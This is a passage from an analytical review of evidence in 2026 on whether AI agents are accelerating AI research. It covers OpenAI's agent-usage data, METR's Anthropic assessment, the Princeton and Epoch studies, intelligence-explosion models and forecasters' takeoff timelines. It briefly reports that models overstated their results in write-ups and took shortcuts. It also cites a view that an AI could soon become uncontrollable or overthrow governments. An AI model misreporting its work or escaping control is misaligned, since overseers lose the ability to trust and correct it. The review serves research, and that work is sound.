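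In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI noted that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its supply of compute had grown significantly. A researcher with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without any help from AI, and the count does not measure whether the extra experiments were worth running.

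To find out what researchers used the agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty AI research tasks. The scheme has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Agents did more in every phase in August than in January. By Long's figures, output of research and infrastructure code grew most, by about 198,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) per researcher per day. Technical help and review grew by 159,000, and launching, monitoring and debugging runs by 133,000.

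High-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. Counting tokens exaggerates how minor planning was, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for an experiment can take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI said that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so people probably were in charge, as the small share suggests.

OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, on both easier and harder tasks. The figures exclude sessions with an unclear outcome, which probably removes much of the work that is hardest to judge. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Some interventions may have been trivial. But these tasks are shorter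 than the several-day ones in OpenAI's definition of the intern, so the intern meets that definition largely because the definition allows for human direction.

Research doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion to the work agents do. Suppose that writing code and running experiments take up 40% of researchers' time, and that agents make this part three times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes about 73% of the old time, and research goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even if agents did their part instantly, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI likewise expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort, and the overall pace of progress to lag behind its metrics, but it added that many of its staff felt agents were meaningfully speeding up research.

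One episode in the post suggests that compute was already a bottleneck. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, to more secure computers after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the compute researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Compute for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop (so the Astra class had been using about a quarter of the total). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the episode as a measure of how little a safety restriction achieves. The episode is also evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that compute limits the speed of takeoff, because researchers who lost access to one model already had other experiments that needed the chips.

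### *An Alien Mind*

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (Pachocki, 2026). He thought the systems of the next few years would likely bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones and play a growing part in their own development. He did not publish the internal results, so outsiders cannot tell how strong they are.

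Pachocki's forecast resembles Yudkowsky's, but he explains it differently. He called automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". OpenAI concluded around 2017 that more computing power brought consistent returns across several research projects, and it has since concentrated on the few methods that scale best. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, and he observed that the groups with the most compute tend to make the most algorithmic progress. On this account, automated researchers will eventually improve the computers as well.

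This is much closer to the continuous account of self-improvement. A company adds compute in increments, so if progress depends on compute, it should come in increments too, though they may be large. Yudkowsky had tied his jump to an AI that masters AI theory, but Pachocki described a field with hardly any such theory to master. He called deep learning largely an experimental science, in which big training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them. He said it has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will behave in situations unlike its training.

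He also thought researchers were unlikely to find such a theory soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". That exception means Yudkowsky could still be right. If an AI worked out why training succeeds or fails, people or machines might design far better methods all at once, with less trial and error. Pachocki did not predict this, and nobody knows whether a theory that powerful exists.

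The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called 6 September "RSI day at OpenAI" and joked that recursive self-improvement was the company's new AGI. The joke has some substance, since "recursive self-improvement" had come to have about as many meanings as "AGI".

Kahn thought Pachocki's argument was still circular, because Pachocki's best reason for building much smarter AI was to defend against other AI, yet he also hoped that companies would slow down. How that conflict is resolved could affect the length of a takeoff as much as any technical bottleneck. Pachocki expected progress to depend increasingly on whether developers could trust their methods for monitoring AI.

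Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, drew the most dramatic conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. He was responding mainly to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but he thought it fitted what OpenAI and Anthropic had said about themselves. He allowed that the estimates might be wrong, bottlenecks might appear or the laboratories might stop.

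Mowshowitz's argument for a fast takeoff extends a curve and doesn't require a threshold. If he is right, the prediction that takeoff takes only days to months may gain support, but the prediction of a jump will not. His remark about bottlenecks is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's post, in which the company named two bottlenecks, compute and the parts of research that agents do worst.

### Agents write two research papers

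Pachocki conceded that today's training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. A group led from Princeton University had spent the summer testing AI on work that is hard to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

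The agents could not look up the answers, because nobody had published them. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, separate credit for experiments and full internet access.

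The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. People fixed only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. But the original authors firmly rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work.

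Twelve of the project's collaborators had predicted the results beforehand, though one skipped some of the questions.

| Question | What the collaborators expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Would a paper earn at least a weak acceptance? | 30% chance (median) | No, the authors rejected both |
| Would the agents find anything of interest to the authors? | 60% chance (median) | Yes, a few minor findings |
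| Would they take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Would they get stuck on errors they could not fix? | 9 of 11 said yes | No |

These people work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Most of them underestimated the agents' engineering ability, but they were about right that the agents' research would disappoint.

The agents began well, with hypotheses much like the human authors' own. They then abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to settle anything. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but committed to one approach after five. Neither agent spent half its budget for model use. Other AI systems repeatedly reviewed both agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller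 claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues thought these reviews suggested a possible route to rapid improvement. If AI can already recognise poor research, a company could use its verdicts as a training signal, and AI's research judgement might then improve as quickly as its coding has. But they could not tell whether AI has this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

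The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and nearly all the same failures appeared. A larger doubt is whether open-ended research matters much for building better AI, and they acknowledge that they do not know how much a leading laboratory depends on it. If Clark is right that progress comes mostly from making systems bigger and fixing what breaks, agents like these could speed up AI development a great deal even if they cannot write a publishable paper.

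All of this is consistent with OpenAI's announcement. An agent that handles every engineering step but chooses badly among experiments fits the company's definition of an intern fairly well, though it falls far short of the autonomous researcher due in March 2028.

### Inventing a method and doing a job

In a narrower test of originality, Epoch AI examined whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing it. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

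Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weak evidence about whether AI is becoming more inventive. They still did not solve the task, which suggests that making full use of a known idea also takes some skill.

Epoch compared the models with a human method that had worked, which makes the test harder in one respect. Many researchers try ideas for new training methods and end up with nothing to publish, and nobody gave a group of them the same budget and deadline. The test shows that these models did not match a human success, but it doesn't show how they compare with an ordinary researcher in a typical week.

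Epoch also gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own office work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its own staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An Epoch researcher had made a smaller attempt in February, when AI failed all of his tasks. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

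Newer versions of both models came out within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on realistic work, 17 points more than its predecessor, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. The two new models roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so those scores would not have shown which one had improved at realistic work.

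None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A score of 82% is compatible with failing every task by that standard, because one serious fault may make a piece of work unusable. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, much as the agents in the Princeton study did. They also had trouble picking out the main findings. They preferred their own work to better work by people, which could cause problems for any plan to let AI judge AI research.

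### Time horizons

METR's results were much more impressive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models could manage tasks of about an hour. The best public models had now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

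Twenty-seven hours is almost three and a half working days, which is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's "a few days". METR's result therefore independently supports the claim that OpenAI had met its intern target, at least for tasks whose answers a computer can check. But a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds *half* the time, so anyone giving the model tasks that long would need a good way to identify the failures.

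If the time horizon kept growing at the same rate until March 2028, it would reach roughly 590 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. Many worthwhile research projects take less time than that. On this measure alone, OpenAI's second target looks well within reach.

The measure is limited because it depends on checkable answers. METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and better models clearly save people time on such work. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training script got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight.

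METR also set tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good tests is a routine part of AI research, so the first failure is directly relevant to automating it. METR did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but it had no comparable figure for how fast.

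### Steady gains so far

The second of the five predictions was that progress would jump at a threshold. At METR's current rate, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, so a model one year ahead of trend would have raised the record from 27 hours to about 270 in a single step. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were ten years ahead of trend. METR has published no time horizon results that come close to showing such a jump. However, its tests cover only public models, so a jump inside a laboratory would not appear until the company released the system.

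Time horizons once doubled every seven months and now double in a little under four. The fast camp would expect doubling times to shorten before a takeoff, but Christiano predicted this too. The steepest growth in the record is the 124-fold rise in OpenAI's use of agents, which measures how people use AI more than what AI can do.

Progress was also very uneven across parts of research. By late 2026 agents could do the engineering for a whole paper and beat skilled people at making code run faster, but they chose poor experiments and could not design a useful test. OpenAI's researchers had handed agents a lot of coding and debugging but almost no planning. This is the "boring automation" that Christiano expected in 2022.

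The fast camp can still answer, as one of its defenders did in 2024, that the jump is not due until AI can do AI research as people do. The Princeton and Epoch studies are good evidence that no public model could do so in 2026. This defence is fair, so the record cannot refute the prediction, but the evidence so far moderately favours the continuous account. Yudkowsky's view would have gained strong support if AI had gone from useless to brilliant at AI research without a long mediocre stage in between. That stage has now lasted at least a year, and mediocre AI has been useful enough for OpenAI to reorganise its work around it.

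If there is a threshold ahead, it is most likely in research judgement. Agents already do most of the engineering, so people's choices about what to try take up a growing share of the time. If AI became good at those choices within one or two model generations, research could speed up abruptly even though the underlying ability had improved quite smoothly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A gradual rise from scores of 1 and 2 over several generations would fit Christiano's view, while going from firm rejection to acceptance in one generation, across a good number of papers, would be the first real sign of the jump Yudkowsky predicted.

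## Whether AI is speeding up AI research, August to December 2026

The takeoff dispute is about how fast AI improves. AI agents can do most of a laboratory's engineering without speeding up that improvement, for instance if the company has no spare chips for the extra experiments. In November 2026 METR used Anthropic's own data to estimate the pace of improvement inside the company, and several forecasters then moved their dates for automated AI research much earlier. Whether a faster pace leads to a takeoff depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

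### When self-improvement runs away

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this feedback with a fixed amount of compute. In the model, AI does all the research, the research improves AI software, and better software allows more research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much work.

Good ideas get harder to find, however, and this slows the loop. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Each doubling of that total takes twice as much new work as the last one, but in the meantime the AI workforce has grown by a factor of 2^r. So each doubling takes

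2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling of effort, compared with the last | 23% more | the same | 13% less |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month | 30 months | 10 months | 5.8 months |
| Gain in software efficiency by then | 128-fold | 1,024-fold | 4,096-fold |

Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, but the length of a takeoff also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 1.2, the ten doublings take almost three years. The same two unknowns appeared in the 2008 debate. In the equation dy/dt = my^k, *k* equals 2 − 1/r, so an *r* of 1.2 gives a *k* of about 1.17, but *r* does not determine *m*.

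At r = 1.2, efficiency grows without a jump. On paper the doublings add up to less than eight months, after which efficiency is infinite, but it passes through every level on the way, and no discovery in the model is bigger than those before and after it. So a person can believe that AI research done by AI is the decisive feedback loop, and even that it will lead to explosive growth, without believing that progress jumps at a threshold. The early stages would also look unremarkable, because the first three doublings take 2.6 months at r = 1.2 and 3 months at r = 1, a difference that noisy data could easily hide.

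To estimate *r*, Forethought compared how fast software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For example, if efficiency triples in a year while cumulative research effort grows 2.5-fold, *r* is log 3 / log 2.5, or 1.2. Forethought found that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for the two possible outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

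These estimates are unreliable. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree so much because all the empirical work so far has relied on flawed data and models. One difficulty is that past progress came partly from researchers having more compute every year. If labour and compute matter equally and have grown at the same rate, a measured *r* of 1.2 falls to 0.6 once compute stops growing, and the loop fades. But better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they do so in full proportion, a fixed stock of chips can run ever more experiments, and *r* returns to 1.2. This twofold difference in *r* is enough to determine whether an explosion happens, and the historical data are not enough to establish which assumption is closer to the truth.

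### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR instead measured whether progress had already sped up. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, for a total equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

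The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

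METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit that readers could miss from headlines such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outside tests also found AI strongest on such tasks, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less.

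METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is 0.9 above normal, so AI's contribution on its own gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

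or progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The result is sensitive to both inputs.

| Overall pace | If AI causes 80% of the extra speed | If AI causes 50% | If AI causes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times normal | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| 1.9 times normal | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| 3 times normal | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure and must rely on the judgement of people who saw the data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

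Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company published a document saying that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates come from Anthropic's data.

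The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

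METR's result surprised even people who expected AI to speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Readers found two other explanations for METR's result.

One possibility is that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos in 2026, a new family of models larger than Opus, its previous best. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a pattern in which scores rose sharply with Mythos and otherwise grew at the old rate. METR's graph also includes unreleased models, whose scores are too high for that pattern. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump combined with a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, fitted the points quite well. If that is correct, progress at Anthropic did jump once, but it did so when the company introduced a new line of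 models, and the graph does not link the jump to AI having learned to do research.

The other explanation is that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed it in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In the second half of 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, the best scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast, and nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, and nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

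The timing fits, and earlier work gives the idea some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted unseen data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, caused by reasoning models. METR's figures partly allow for this, since METR thought that causes other than AI had contributed to the change in late 2025. METR claims that AI has since become the main reason the faster pace continues, but its grounds for that claim are redacted.

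If the cause is a better training method that arrived late, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at their new, steady rate in 2027. If the cause is AI's help, and that help improves along with the models, the rise should get steeper. One year of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the 80% is best treated as an informed guess.

### Ten times the research labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explained why AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two if METR's assessment is right. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

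As with Anthropic's threshold, if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimated that it would have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast. She used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Better software in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each, which makes them about equally important. Without extra compute, making software progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. She raised the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported that the company's internal models made them about twelve times as productive.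 Cotra compared the effect to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The staff reports are weak confirmation. In March, Anthropic's research staff had guessed a fourfold gain, which the company itself thought was too high. Another of Anthropic's figures is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain. The company reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Even if those tasks took no human time at all, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast to reach a tenfold gain. Agents might make that possible for coding and debugging, but it is hard to believe they could for choosing research directions, which they hardly touched at OpenAI over the same summer.

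Several things could explain the gap. Claude's share may have grown by October, or the square-root rule may overstate the labour needed. Part of the acceleration may also come from research areas that have recently become more productive, such as training in reasoning. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller than 1.7.

### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

METR's report had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group's December 2025 model used METR's time horizons to forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the spring of 2026 the group moved its forecast dates earlier. By August it preferred a different method, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need.

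The new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be about November 2027. METR, which timed programmers in an experiment, measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although it thought its method understated the uplift.

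Each forecaster then combined the methods with other evidence.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They agreed fairly well about the earliest plausible date and differed by forty years about the latest.

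In August the group also added training time to its model. Earlier versions let a software discovery improve AI almost at once, but a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from most discoveries. The change lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. If a training run takes two months, for instance, there can be at most six generations of AI in a year, however good the researchers are. More efficient algorithms could shorten the runs, but a takeoff lasting days would still require an AI that could improve itself greatly without retraining, like Yudkowsky's seed AI.

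According to the same update, events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario covers about 32 months, from April 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. At 90% of the scenario's speed, superintelligence would arrive in spring 2028, and at 70% in early 2029.

Three months later the group expected faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to calculate the 1.7-fold speed-up above, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if there was no major deliberate slowdown. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

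METR's report was the most important influence on this forecast, so reasons to doubt the report are also reasons to doubt the forecast. The report also badly surprised the forecasting group, whose most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. To produce new dates, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and half of these reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. These few futures were extreme cases, and the group could not say with any confidence why the model had failed.

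Its simpler methods gave later dates, from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One extended the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, assuming no further acceleration, and arrived at July or September 2027. A reader can therefore accept the forecast for 2027 without believing in a runaway loop. The takeoff dispute is about what happens after AI takes over research, which the forecast dates don't cover, and there the group relies on its view that feedback will be strong.

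### Whether compute holds the loop back

Davidson's 2023 model had quantified the gradual view. A week after METR's report, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards an early date for the full automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, which he thought "still could go either way".

He examined each step of the loop and concluded that more capable AI had supplied far more research labour than he had expected. That labour had also roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching increase in compute. He thought this ruled out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips, but not a bottleneck that takes effect later, which he had always considered the most plausible kind. Some algorithms may also work only at a scale nobody has yet reached, so researchers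 with a fixed supply of chips could never discover them.

The present speed-up is weak evidence about a later bottleneck, as a small calculation shows. Let *L* be the multiple by which AI increases research labour, with compute for experiments unchanged. Under Cotra's rule, software progress becomes √L times as fast. If instead a quarter of the time research takes is spent waiting for experiments that extra labour cannot speed up, progress becomes 1/(0.75/L + 0.25) times as fast, which can never exceed four.

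| Research labour | Pace of software progress under the square-root rule | Pace if a quarter of the time is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 4.0 |

The two rules agree to within a few per cent at ten times the labour, roughly Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, but differ by a factor of eight at a thousand times. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which is some evidence against an early ceiling. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a ceiling would be hard to detect anyway while it is still far off.

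Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was the most prominent sceptic of the loop that autumn. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was over a "software-only singularity", a loop in which AI becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient at using a fixed pool of compute and real-world data, and makes something like ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years because he thought the evidence was too weak to justify a higher estimate.

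Kokotajlo put the chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2027 slightly above 50%, and thought that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. He expected current weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people use, to disappear fairly quickly as progress accelerated. That reply assumes the point in dispute, because faster thinking will not remove this weakness on its own if making AI learn from less data requires real-world data or large experiments.

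Patel had expected a debate and was struck by how much the two agreed, including that their probabilities were not hugely different. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because evidence four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's would move someone from 20% to 50%. Erdil had also already moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. His earlier appearance on Patel's podcast opened with the claim that artificial general intelligence would take another three decades, but by November 2026 his middle estimate for full automation was 2040.

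In December Anthropic's chief science officer published a different measure of progress, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. It has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But more compute and better algorithms both reduce it, so the trend alone does not show which contributed more.

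Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss doesn't measure the later stage of training, in which models learn to reason, so it wouldn't show an acceleration of the kind nostalgebraist described. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If they act on that, they will be deliberately slowing down, a scenario the AI Futures Project's forecast excludes.

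### Patel's change of mind

Patel had been a sceptic. In his November essay he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's progress in mathematics had impressed Patel most. AI had reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and had since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or founding new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved the prize problem without doing either.

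He thought this kind of ability would be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling conjectures provides only part of it. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. He gave the transformer as an example. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued to him that people could have invented it two years earlier because most of the ideas were already in circulation. A tireless searcher who knew all the neighbouring fields might have combined them sooner.

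Patel's comparison is good, but a proof is right or wrong and takes little work to check, whereas the value of a training method may become clear only after an expensive run at full scale. The agents in the Princeton study had good ideas too, but tested them badly. Patel's argument is strongest for the many small improvements that a cheap experiment can confirm, and these may well be most of what a laboratory needs.

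Patel did not extend the argument to work in general. A reader who used AI at work every day objected that no such thing was happening there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he replied that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn does hold back their productivity. He called the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work totally wrong.

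### From 1.7 times to a takeoff

A speed-up of 1.7 times, if it is real, is strong evidence for the first of the five predictions, that AI research done by AI is the decisive loop. Hanson had doubted that a small team with good tools could achieve anything similar, and Engelbart's team never did. The speed-up gives little support to the second prediction, of a jump at a threshold, because AI's help grew large while people still chose the research directions, as Christiano had expected. However, a runaway loop would not require a jump.

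The present pace of progress, 1.7 times normal, is much too slow for the fifth prediction, that AI will go from human level to far beyond it in days to months. If that passage requires five years of progress at the normal pace, it would take almost three years at the present pace, one year at 5 times normal, and three months at 20 times. A takeoff of months therefore requires the speed-up to keep growing.

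Whether AI's contribution to the pace of AI progress is growing depends on which of METR's figures one uses. In one calculation, the AI Futures Project assumed that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. If that factor rose to 1.7 in November, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or three and a half times, in six months. At that rate, the factor would reach nearly 10 by November 2027. If METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall pace is right, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.24 and has barely changed since May. Both figures are within the range METR said would not surprise it.

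Christiano, the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, took the faster possibility seriously. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nobody slowed down there was a one-in-three chance, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He also argued that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be more than people could compete with or control, contrary to Reed's view that AI must first practise in the wider economy. In 2018 he had already put the probability of a fast takeoff at one in three, and he now thought one could come within months.

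Nobody has yet measured *r* under the conditions the model assumes. At Anthropic, people still do part of the research, and the company's supply of chips keeps growing. If AI takes over the rest of the work, the test will be whether software efficiency doubles faster than before on the same number of chips.

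## Economic effects and competition between developers by December 2026

The predictions about the economy and competition can be tested before 2028. Yudkowsky expected AI to change the economy little before takeoff and thought one project could get far ahead of the others. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy first, with many firms competing and none far ahead.

### AI revenue as evidence

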